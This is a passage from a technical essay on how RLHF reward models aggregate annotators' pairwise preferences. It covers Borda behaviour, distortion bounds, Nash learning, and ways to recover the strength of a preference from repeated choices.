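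They did not list resistance to strategic reporting among their reasons. It would hardly have mattered in their setting, where contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had no obvious personal stake in how a simulated robot walked. The method was meant to convey a goal to the machine and did not have to settle a conflict between people who wanted different things.

Whitfill and Slocum similarly explain that earlier alignment researchers avoided cardinal feedback because they feared noise, poorly calibrated scales and mental effort. Mental effort may be less of a problem for text, since they report anecdotally that their annotators took only about 6–10% longer to state what an improvement was worth in money than to make a plain choice.

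Researchers chose binary comparisons for convenience, so the protection against exaggeration is a side effect. The rest of the training process may not preserve that protection, because nobody designed that process with strategic annotators in mind.

### Ties and abstentions

Christiano and colleagues let their contractors pick the better of two clips, mark them as equally good, or say they could not compare them, so the choice was not forced. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that a contractor could not compare were discarded. In tests with computer-generated feedback, the researchers observed that ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as ties were not too common.

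A forced binary choice turns these answers into votes. An annotator who is indifferent gains nothing from picking either response, so the truthfulness argument does not predict what they will do. Schmitz and Tröger exclude indifference from their model for simplicity. If indifferent people choose at random, they add noise. Suppose that 12 of 100 annotators prefer B, 8 prefer A and 80 don't care. If the 80 choose at random, A wins about a third of the time, although three-fifths of those with a preference favor B. If they tend to click the first response, the display order could easily decide the result.

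The developer also can't tell a five-to-five split among ten people who don't care from one among ten people who care a great deal. The first split needs no further attention, but the second is a serious disagreement, and the developer might want to look for a third response that both sides could accept.

Adding a "no preference" button would reveal some of this without creating a reason to lie. If pressing it adds nothing to either side, an annotator who prefers A still does at least as well by voting for A. The button can even recover some information about intensity, because judging a pair takes effort. Someone with a gap of 1 has much less reason to make that effort than someone with a gap of 7, so those who care least are the most likely to abstain. This does not contradict the proof, because the effort works like a small payment. Schmitz and Tröger cite a 2004 result by Börgers that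 voluntary majority voting produces higher average utility than compulsory voting when people have private costs of voting and independent preferences.

Paid contractors might abuse a skip button to avoid difficult pairs, which is a reason to force a choice. But difficulty can be informative. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications. A forced choice would record their hesitant answers the same way as answers from people who were certain.

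## Estimating how much welfare the lost intensity costs

### The loss in the ten-annotator example

A beats B in the forced choice even though A's total utility is 48 and B's is 62, so the ten annotators lose 14 of the 62 available points, or 23%.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly the minority feels. Suppose the three who prefer B always value it at 9, and only their utility for A changes. The seven who prefer A still value A at 6 and B at 5, so B's total stays at 62 and A wins every vote.

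| The three's utility for A | Their gap | Total for A | Loss from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 66 | none |
| 6 | 3 | 60 | 3% |
| 4 | 5 | 54 | 13% |
| 2 | 7 | 48 | 23% |
| 0 | 9 | 42 | 32% |

In the first row everyone has a gap of 1, and the majority's favorite also has the higher average utility. This holds whenever all gaps are equal, because the larger group then has more at stake in total. Choosing the majority's favorite lowers average utility once the three people in the minority have gaps above 7/3, because their combined stake then exceeds the majority's 7 points.

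These percentages depend on where the scale starts. If each annotator added 10 points to both utilities, choosing A would still lose 14 points, but that would be only 9% of 162. Percentage losses therefore need a meaningful zero, such as a response that is of no use to anyone.

### The worst case when people rank without noise

A developer who has only the votes can't calculate the loss, because it depends on the missing utilities. But it is possible to ask how large the loss could be. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers:

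distortion = the largest possible value of (best average utility / average utility delivered)

In the example, the ratio is 62/48, or about 1.29. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the achievable welfare, and a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

Without any assumption about utilities, a majority vote has unbounded distortion. If the seven valued A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the three valued A at 0 and B at 10, the totals would be 0.7 for A and 30 for B, a ratio of about 43. Replacing the 0.1 with a smaller number can make the ratio arbitrarily large. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no deterministic rule has bounded distortion under these conditions, and with many voters the best randomized rule ignores the votes and picks a winner uniformly at random.

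Theorists usually avoid this by assuming that each person's utilities add up to the same total, conventionally 1. The ten annotators' ratings also have a constant total, since 6 + 5 and 2 + 9 are both 11. With two responses and a seven-to-three vote for A, the most welfare is lost when the seven are almost indifferent and the three care only about B. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the totals are then about 3.5 for A and 6.5 for B, a ratio of 1.86. If the vote is nearly tied, the ratio can approach 3.

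The guarantees get much worse as the number of responses, m, grows. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the classical results for people who rank the responses exactly in order of utility. The best deterministic rule is plurality, which picks the response that most people rank first, and its distortion grows in proportion to m². This is because the plurality winner is the favorite of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m². According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), the best randomized rule's distortion grows only with the square root of m.

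The Borda rule does far worse, although many theorists consider it a better voting rule than plurality. It gives a response one point for every response that a person ranks below it, and the highest total wins. Here is a case with three annotators and four responses:

| | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | P | Q | R | S |
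| Annotator 2 | R | Q | S | P |
| Annotator 3 | S | Q | P | R |

Q wins under the Borda rule with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. But if each annotator values their favorite at 0.997 and everything else at 0.001, Q's total utility is 0.003, while P, R and S each have 0.999, or 333 times as much. Shrinking the 0.001 toward zero makes the ratio grow without limit, so the rule's distortion is unbounded. The rule gives second place two-thirds as many points as first place, even when the annotator considers the second-place response nearly worthless. Plurality avoids this particular problem by counting only first places, which have a guaranteed minimum value.

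### Why standard training follows the Borda rule

The Borda rule matters here because reward models follow it. With pairwise comparisons, a response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons ranks the responses by this score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

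Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument, which goes as follows:

1. For each response, compare its actual average win rate with the average win probability that the fitted scores imply. If the actual rate is higher, raising the response's score reduces the penalty. If it is lower, lowering the score does.
2. At the best fit, neither change helps, so the two averages are equal for every response.
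3. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher implied average win probability too. All responses face the same opponents (if a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win), so only a higher fitted score can produce this.

The consequences become visible with more than two responses. Suppose the developer adds C and D to the original pair. The seven value the four responses A, B, C and D at 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the three value them at 2, 9, 4 and 3. If everyone chooses without noise, the win rates are:

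| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

The reward model now scores B above A. Its scores imply that A beats B in about 43% of comparisons, although the annotators chose A in 70%. B also has the highest average utility, so in this case pooling corrected the error caused by the forced choice. This happened because the three annotators who prefer B to A also rank A below C and D, which lowers A's score, while the seven who prefer A still rank B second.

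This is a poor substitute for measuring intensity. If the developer had added only C, A would have stayed ahead with a Borda score of 70% to B's 65%. D changed the result, even though nobody ranks it above third. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies in the comparison data can then affect which answer scores highest.

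Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport. If two of the seven claimed to like B less than C and D, B's Borda score would fall to 63% and A would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda score replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses that person likes less, then averages these shares across people. An extreme utility therefore counts for no more than a place at the top or bottom of that person's ranking. In one of their experiments with artificial data, each response had a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equaled that number. From 0.8 upward, half of the people had a utility of twice the number and the other half had a utility of zero, so the average utility still equaled the number. A response at 0.9 had a higher average utility than one at 0.7 but a lower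 Borda score (0.5 versus 0.8). The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

They also give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

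The ranking does match average utility if differences between people vary randomly in the same way for every response. This might be roughly true of general differences in taste. The condition fails for the Pell Grant and for the phrase that three of the ten annotators find insulting, because one response provokes much stronger feelings in a particular group. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that developers should always follow the stronger feelings.

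Real reward models don't exactly meet the assumptions of the proof. In particular, their scores can't vary independently, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. Halpern and colleagues discuss constructed cases in which this makes a reward model score one response above another that every annotator prefers. The Borda result is best read as a description of the training target, and real models have further errors.

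### Why noise makes the worst case less bad

An unbounded distortion would be alarming if people chose without noise. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each annotator chooses noisily, following a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1. The noise then carries some information about intensity, even if each person makes only one choice.

In the original example, the seven prefer A by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the three prefer B by 0.7. At a β of 5, the seven choose A 62% of the time and the three choose it 3% of the time. The seven often pick the response they like less because they hardly care, while the three almost never do. A's pooled win rate is therefore 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 44%, and B wins. With less noise, A wins 51% of comparisons at a β of 10 and 62% at a β of 20.

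Strong preferences still count for too little in the pooled win rate, because the chance of choosing a response follows a logistic curve that flattens as the utility gap grows. At a β of 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance from 50% to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it from 50% to 99.3%, so ten times the gap has only about four times the effect. If the chance rose in a straight line with the gap, the average gap could be calculated exactly from the pooled win rate.

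### A limit for every method

Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct a population that no method can handle. Here is their construction at a β of 5:

- About 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0.
- The remaining 80.1% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1.

The second group is about four times as large as the first, which exactly offsets the weaker effect of its smaller gaps. When the special response is compared with any other, people in the first group choose it 99.3% of the time and people in the second choose it 37.8% of the time:

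0.199 × 99.3% + 0.801 × 37.8% ≈ 50%

Everybody is indifferent between any two of the other responses, so those comparisons also come out at 50%. But the special response has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of each of the others.

If each person makes a single comparison, the data look like a series of fair coin tosses, whichever response is the special one. More data only confirms that every win rate is 50%. A method can therefore do no better than guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. With ten responses, a random pick has an average utility of about 0.092, and the best response has 2.2 times that utility. With a hundred responses, the ratio is 2.4.

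Making the 0.1 smaller and adjusting the group sizes to keep the win rates at 50% raises the ratio a little further. In the limit of many responses and tiny gaps, Gölz and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the distortion of any method that sees one comparison per person:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The bound is about 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.53 for a β of 5 and 5.00 for a β of 10. Unless β is small, the fraction on the right is close to 1 and the bound is roughly half of β. The bound equals the logistic curve's slope for very small gaps divided by its average slope up to a gap of 1, so it measures how far the curve departs from a straight line.

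The bound is therefore worst for the most consistent annotators, even though a developer would normally want consistency. If a person always picks the response they like better, their choices reveal nothing about how much better they like it.

If each person compares several pairs, a method could in principle look for patterns within one person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method that is no more likely than a random pick to choose a response that loses to every other one. Both standard training and its main rival below meet this condition. The way past the limit is to have the same person judge the same pair repeatedly, since enough independent choices would reveal that person's gap.

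Gölz and colleagues consider a user who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a bound of about 2.34, so even the best method might deliver only 43% of the achievable average utility. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst-case guarantee. The figure is a poor guide to typical losses because it comes from a population designed to balance perfectly. But the construction shows that a developer can't rule out a large loss by looking at win rates, however many people take part.

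### How close standard training comes to the limit

Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, trains the model without the scores, toward a mix of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound, so no method has a better guarantee when each person makes one comparison.

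Standard training has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues first consider training that is free to move to whichever response has the highest score, which is the Borda winner. They show that its distortion can approach β when β is large, about twice the limit, and that it is never more than the square of the limit. Alipour and Goyal later proved that it is at most twice the limit if all pairs are compared equally often, which is a tighter result for a β above roughly 4. Taking the better of the two upper bounds gives:

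| β | Nash learning | Standard training, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always give the better result. In the four-response example, it would choose A, which wins 70% of its comparisons against each of the others. Standard training would choose B, which has a higher average utility than A.

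Plurality is the best deterministic rule without noise, but Alipour and Goyal show that with noise its distortion can grow exponentially with β until it reaches the order of the number of responses. The cause is vote splitting, in which several similar good responses divide the first-place votes and a worse one wins. Asking people only for their favorite from a long list can therefore lose much more welfare than asking them to compare pairs.

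The same problem affects public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and the site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to these choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful on average than another model. The risk increases if some pairs appear more often than others, and they note that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. For some sampling patterns, the loss has no upper limit.

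### When the model must stay close to its starting point

The discussion so far assumes that training can move the model to any response. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. This penalty can increase the welfare lost to errors in the scores.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three kinds of response. When β is 10, almost everyone values the first at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, while about one person in 2,200 values the second at 1 and the others at 0. The first response therefore has an average utility of about 0.1, which is 220 times that of the second.

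Nearly all the comparisons in the training data are against the third response. The first response wins 0.035% of these and the second wins 0.050%, because the few people who like the second almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores the second response above the first. This error matters only because training can't move to the third response, which is by far the best and has the highest score. The reference model almost never produces the third response, and the penalty prevents training from making it common. Training therefore favors the second response over the first, even though the first is better. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee here, measured against the best model that stays equally close to the reference model.

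This result depends on an extreme mismatch, in which annotators mostly judge a kind of response that the model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) For standard training with capped reward scores, it finds that distortion is roughly proportional to β × B in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is the logarithm of the largest allowed ratio between how common a response is in the comparison data and in the reference model's output. If no response is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, B is about 2.3. If the two match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible growth rate. The paper's lay summary concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

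A developer can act on this more easily than on most results about distortion. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as having annotators compare pairs of responses generated by the reference model, so the two distributions roughly match. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses has more reason to worry. Matching the distributions does not remove the lower bound, though, because no way of sampling responses can distinguish two populations that produce the same win rates.

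### If the goal is the response most people prefer

These losses are all measured in average utility. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people, or who thinks a model should give the answer most people prefer, will see no loss in the original example, because A won.

For such a person, the problem with standard training is that it may not follow the majority. With four responses, A beats each of the others by 70% to 30%, so it is the Condorcet winner, the response that wins a majority against every other one. Many theorists hold that a good voting rule should always choose the Condorcet winner, but the pooled Bradley–Terry fit chose B. This person would consider that choice a mistake, though a utilitarian would welcome it as a partial repair.

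Xiao and colleagues argue that the mistake is less common in practice than the theory suggests. They show that a reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first if each pair in the data has only one label, either because only one annotator judged it or because the developer replaced several judgments with the majority's choice. In the example, majority labels would give A three wins, B two, C one and D none, so A would come first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce their data to majority labels. Majority labels omit the size of each majority as well as the strength of each preference, but Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion for the Borda rule and for choosing the response with the most majority wins.

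The result is less reassuring when only one annotator judges each pair. Each "majority" is then one person's choice, so the Condorcet winner in the data, the response that won all its comparisons, may not be the one most people prefer. If the developer picked an annotator at random for each of A's three pairs, A would win all three only about 34% of the time. Majority labels from a large group are much better evidence of what most people prefer.

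Noise also makes this goal harder to reach. At a β of 5, A wins only 44% of the choices between A and B, although 70% of people prefer it, because those people care too little to choose it consistently. Even a very large group would therefore produce a majority label for B. A developer who wants to follow the majority needs careful annotators, but one who wants high average utility can benefit when people with little at stake choose carelessly.

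## Recovering one person's intensity from repeated choices

A developer can estimate how strongly one person prefers A to B by having them judge the pair many times and using the Bradley–Terry formula to infer the utility gap from how often they choose A.

If p is the annotator's chance of picking A over B, the odds of picking A are p / (1 − p). The model sets these odds equal to exp(β(u(A) − u(B))). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by β gives the gap:

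u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is the log-odds of picking A. The developer doesn't know p, and has to use the share of repeats in which the annotator picked A. These are the results for 100 repeats and a β of 1:

| Choices of A out of 100 | Odds | Log-odds (estimated gap) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 99 | 4.60 | 1.0 |
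| 100 | infinite | infinite | – |

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance alone causes. Each of the seven annotators who prefer A by 1 point would pick it in about 73 of 100 repeats, so that many repeats would measure the strength of each one's preference fairly well.

The repeats have to be independent. An annotator who remembers the last answer may give it again, which makes a mild preference look strong. Spacing the repeats out helps, and people do then change their answers. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. Their answers were often inconsistent, even though they could also report indifference. But if the repeats are too far apart, the preference may change. Someone who strongly prefers A one week and B the next would pick each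 half the time and appear indifferent.

### Choices that always come out the same way

An annotator who picks A 100 times out of 100 gets an infinite estimate, because the formula divides by zero. No real preference is infinite, but many finite ones would usually produce this record. At a β of 1, someone with a gap of 3 has a less than 1% chance of picking A every time, compared with 51% for a gap of 5 and 91% for a gap of 7. The developer can therefore conclude that the gap is probably above 3, but can't tell how far above.

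Statisticians often avoid the infinite estimate by adding half a choice to each side. This gives a log-odds of 5.3 for 100 out of 100 choices and 7.6 for 1,000 out of 1,000, so the result depends mostly on how many times the developer asked.

Estimates are also unstable when the annotator almost always picks the same option. Out of 100 choices, going from 73 choices of A to 74 raises the estimate by 0.05, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. If annotators carelessly hit the wrong button 1% of the time, whatever they prefer, even the strongest preference will come out at about 4.6.

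In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone warned that proportions of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable. With equal numbers of judgments, his formula gives the 55% nearly nine times as much weight as the 99%.

This is a problem for a developer looking for strong minority preferences. At a β of 1, each of the three annotators who prefer B by 7 points would pick A only about once in 1,100 choices. Measuring their gap directly would take many thousands of repeats, while a hundred are enough for annotators who hardly care.

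### Gaps without levels or units

Since the formula contains only the gap, repeated choices can't show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

This does little harm, because only gaps matter when one response replaces another. Whitfill and Slocum prove a version of this for whole models. Two sets of scores express the same preferences between models exactly when multiplying every score in the first set by the same positive number, then adding a constant that can differ between prompts, gives the second set. To weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, the developer therefore needs both gaps in the same units.

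The units are a more serious problem, because log-odds measure β times the gap. Repeating the comparison makes the estimate of this product more precise but doesn't separate β from the gap. If an annotator's β is the same for all pairs, the developer can learn that one gap is three times as large as another, but not how large either is. Even that assumption is doubtful, since people may well choose more noisily between two long technical answers than between two short greetings.

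Comparing two people's recovered gaps requires that both have the same β. Suppose all ten annotators have a β of 1. The recovered gaps then add up to 7 in favor of A and 21 in favor of B, which is correct. But if the seven who prefer A are careful workers with a β of 4, their gaps appear to be 4 each and add up to 28, so A seems better. The result reverses when the seven's β is more than three times that of the other three. Repeated choices can't distinguish a careful person from one who has strong feelings or one who is deliberately consistent.

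The developer could try to remove β by having everyone judge the same calibration pair, then dividing each person's log-odds by their log-odds on that pair. This assumes that the calibration pair matters equally to everyone. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar assumption when they divide each annotator's stated amounts of money by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem, which allows rescaling but concerns a single set of preferences, which they take to be the developer's. When the aim is to average several people's utilities, rescaling each person's separately changes how much each person counts.

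### Where the idea comes from

Thurstone observed that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He explained this by supposing that the impression an object makes, such as the apparent quality of a handwriting sample, fluctuates around a typical value. The observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. How often the observer picks one sample over the other then shows how far apart their typical impressions are, in units of the fluctuation. He developed the method for one observer who compares every pair many times and may not call two samples equal. He was more cautious about pooling single judgments from many people, but considered it safe if prejudices did not split the group.

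Impressions of some objects can fluctuate more than impressions of others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three samples, A, B and C. People pick B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time, but the gap between C and B is one and a half times the gap between B and A because impressions of C fluctuate more.

Bradley and Terry used a logistic curve where Thurstone had used a normal one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described the same model in 1928 for rating chess players, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. They add that the two curves usually give very similar results. The curves differ most near certainty, where the data are weakest. Under Bradley–Terry, the preference for an option chosen 99.9% of the time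 is 6.9 times as strong as for one chosen 73% of the time. Under the simplest version of Thurstone's law, it is only 5.0 times as strong.

In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu showed, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, that one can do without a specific curve. Ryan sets out the two conditions that Debreu used:

- If someone picks A over B at least as often as C over D, they also pick A over C at least as often as B over D, and the reverse holds too.
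- There are enough options in between. For example, if someone picks A over B 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, there must be some other option that they pick A over exactly 80% of the time.

If both hold, there is a utility function for which a larger gap always means a higher choice frequency. Davidson and Marschak (1958) note in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that such a function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

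Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that the uniqueness depends on a decision to read choice frequencies as differences in utility. Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The two gaps are equal on the log-odds scale. But Bradley and Terry's original strengths for the three options would be 81, 9 and 1, which predict the same choices. If these strengths were the utilities, A's lead over B would be nine times B's lead over C. No number of repeats could show which scale measures welfare, so a developer who averages log-odds has to justify that scale on other grounds.

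### Easy choices and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In a second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

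Davidson and Marschak noticed the same difficulty. People always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps in value, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000, a conclusion they call "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore covers only sets of options in which no choice is certain. A developer can hardly accept that restriction, because responses to a prompt may range from excellent to dangerous.

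Part of the problem is saturation. The true frequencies might be 99% for the spelling error and 99.9999% for the medical advice. The model would then assign very different gaps, but nobody could collect enough repeats to measure the difference.

The other part would remain even with unlimited data. The spelling error is easy to judge because the two responses are otherwise the same. Thurstone's full law allows for this:

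gap = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the choice frequency on a normal curve, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions of the two responses fluctuate, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. When two responses are nearly identical, an annotator in a generous mood will like both more than usual, so r is close to 1 and the fluctuations almost cancel out. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, a frequency of 99% implies a gap of 3.3 when r is 0, but only 0.33 when r is 0.99. The Bradley–Terry model has no such correlation, so it gives the same gap in both cases, even though in the second the preference is weak and the responses are just easy to compare.

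Thurstone explains that r can't be estimated separately for each pair, because every new pair would add an unknown, leaving more unknowns than equations. He assumed instead that r was practically constant across all pairs, which is implausible if the options in some pairs are nearly identical and those in others have little in common. Ryan reports a related failure in experiments on gambles. People almost never choose an option that is transparently worse in every respect, and models based only on utility gaps can't account for this.

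Frequencies can also make an important difference look small. An annotator without medical training may not notice that one of two answers gives a dangerous dose, and may pick the safe answer only 55% of the time. The log-odds would be 0.2, even though the annotator would care a great deal if they understood the error.

### Chaining through intermediate responses

One reply is that a developer can measure a large gap in smaller steps. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C. Hamilton and colleagues trace this rule to a 1955 paper by Good and show that the model can be derived from it alone. If people always pick accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, the developer can look for responses in between, such as a vague answer or a risky one with a warning, and add up the gaps between neighboring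 responses.

Using intermediate responses works well against saturation. Suppose an annotator has a gap of 7 and a β of 1, and three intermediate responses divide the gap into four equal steps of 1.75. The annotator picks the better response in each step about 85% of the time. With 100 repeats per step, the developer recovers the total of 7 with a standard error of about 0.6. If the developer spent all 400 repeats on the original pair, there would be a 69% chance that every choice went the same way.

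Chaining fails if the gaps do not add up. Baccelli and Mongin describe a counterexample that the statistician Leonard Savage sent to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A version with AI responses might compare a clean answer, the same answer with a spelling error, and a third answer that is about as good but written in another style. An annotator might pick the clean answer over the third 55% of the time, and the third over the misspelled one 55% of the time. The two steps add up to a log-odds of 0.4, so the annotator should pick the clean answer over the misspelled one about 60% of the time, but they would almost always pick the clean one.

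For the spelling error, the chain probably gives a better estimate than the direct comparison, since a gap of 0.4 is reasonable for a minor flaw. But their conflict shows that one set of utilities and one β can't explain all three frequencies, so the developer needs a reason to trust some comparisons over others. Thurstone's correlation suggests using responses that differ to about the same extent and leaving out near-copies. The developer can test a chain by comparing responses two steps apart. If an annotator picks the better response 73% of the time in each of two consecutive steps, they should pick the best of the three over the worst about 88% of the time.

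Even a chain that passes this test measures only how reliably someone can tell responses apart. A joke might have twenty versions, each just noticeably funnier than the last, while only two or three responses separate a safe dose from a lethal one. Adding up the steps could make improving the joke seem more important than getting the dose right. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice frequencies don't measure differences in preference, partly because the underlying theory describes people who lack stable preferences or make mistakes in acting on them. They have more confidence in choices between exchanges of one option for another. A developer could ask an annotator whether they would rather have the spelling error fixed in one answer or the medical error fixed in another. This is still a binary choice, but it directly compares how much the two improvements matter to the annotator. It would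 not show whether either improvement matters more to one person than to another.

### When each pair has only one choice

Whitfill and Slocum point out that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for any pair of responses to a prompt. The observed frequency is then 100% or 0%, so the log-odds are positive or negative infinity.

Hamilton and colleagues give Ford's 1957 condition for finite estimates when each response has its own score. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. A prompt with two responses and one choice fails this condition, so the gap between the two scores would grow without limit as the fit improved.

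Reward models still produce finite scores, because they use the same parameters for every response. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) states that standard RLHF can learn preference strength only from how a model generalizes between comparisons, unless the data include another signal, such as response times.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 different pairs of responses, one polite and one curt, and annotators picked the polite one in 73 of them. A reward model that can detect only politeness will score polite responses 0.99 higher. An annotator who picked A in 73 of 100 repeats would produce the same gap, but here the gap may not reflect anyone's intensity. Perhaps every annotator had a strong preference, and the curt response was much better in 27 of the pairs. A more capable reward model might find what those 27 have in common, and would then assign large gaps to all 100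 pairs. The apparent intensity therefore depends on which pairs the reward model treats as similar, and on whether different people judged them.

Whitfill and Slocum compared such inferred gaps with what annotators said an improvement was worth in money. On pairs outside the training data, a model trained on the money values predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Some of this advantage may come from units, because a model trained on choices cannot learn the scale of the money values, and squared error penalizes a wrong scale. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a fairer measure, the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which does not depend on scale.

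Whitfill and Slocum also found that the money values cluster more tightly around their center than they would in a logistic distribution, and they count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise only in repeated choices between the same two responses and allows the gaps to vary from pair to pair in any way.

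## Recovering average intensity from a varied population

Repeated choices can reveal one annotator's gap between A and B, but the developer needs the average gap over all ten annotators. Having everyone judge the same pair dozens of times is expensive. Asking many people once each and treating their answers as repeats from a single person is cheaper, but it works only if everyone has the same gap.

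### Why single choices from many people fall short

Let the ten annotators stand for a large population in which 70% prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 7 points. B's average lead is then 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.4 points. If everyone judges the pair once and has the same β, B's pooled win rate is the average of their chances of picking B:

| β per point | The 70% pick B | The 30% pick B | B's pooled win rate | Lead if one person had made all the choices |
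|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 97.1% | 55.5% | 0.45 for B |
| 1 | 26.9% | 99.9% | 48.8% | 0.05 for A |
| 2 | 11.9% | over 99.99% | 38.3% | 0.24 for A |
| no noise | 0% | 100% | 30% | – |

B's true average lead is 1.4 points in every row, but B's win rate falls as choices become less noisy, because they then depend less on how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that single choices reveal the average of people's choice probabilities, while average utility depends on the average of their gaps in utility between A and B. Because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps, one average can favor A while the other favors B.

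More annotators would not help. At a β of 1, a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.05 points would also pick B 48.8% of the time. A is the better response for that population and B is the better one in the example, but their single choices look the same. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this holds well beyond the Bradley–Terry model. If people's choice probabilities change continuously with their gaps, no method can reliably rank responses by average utility without some information about who made which choice. (The lower bound on distortion measures how much welfare this can cost.)

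### Averaging repeats from each person

Aiyer and Shao's solution is to have each person compare the same pair several times on the same task. They want to rank AI models, but the method works equally well for two responses. It starts from a way of writing the log-odds as an endless sum, where p is one person's chance of picking A:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

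The power pᵏ is the chance that the person picks A k times in a row. One choice per person gives information about only the first bracket, while d repeated choices give information about the first d brackets.

Suppose someone picks A in four of five repeats. The share of A choices, 4/5, estimates p. To estimate p², the developer can look at all ten ways of picking two of the five repeats. A won both in six of them, so the estimate is 6/10. Doing this for every power up to the fifth, for both A and B, and adding up the terms gives a short formula:

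estimated gap = (1/β) × (H(W) − H(d − W))

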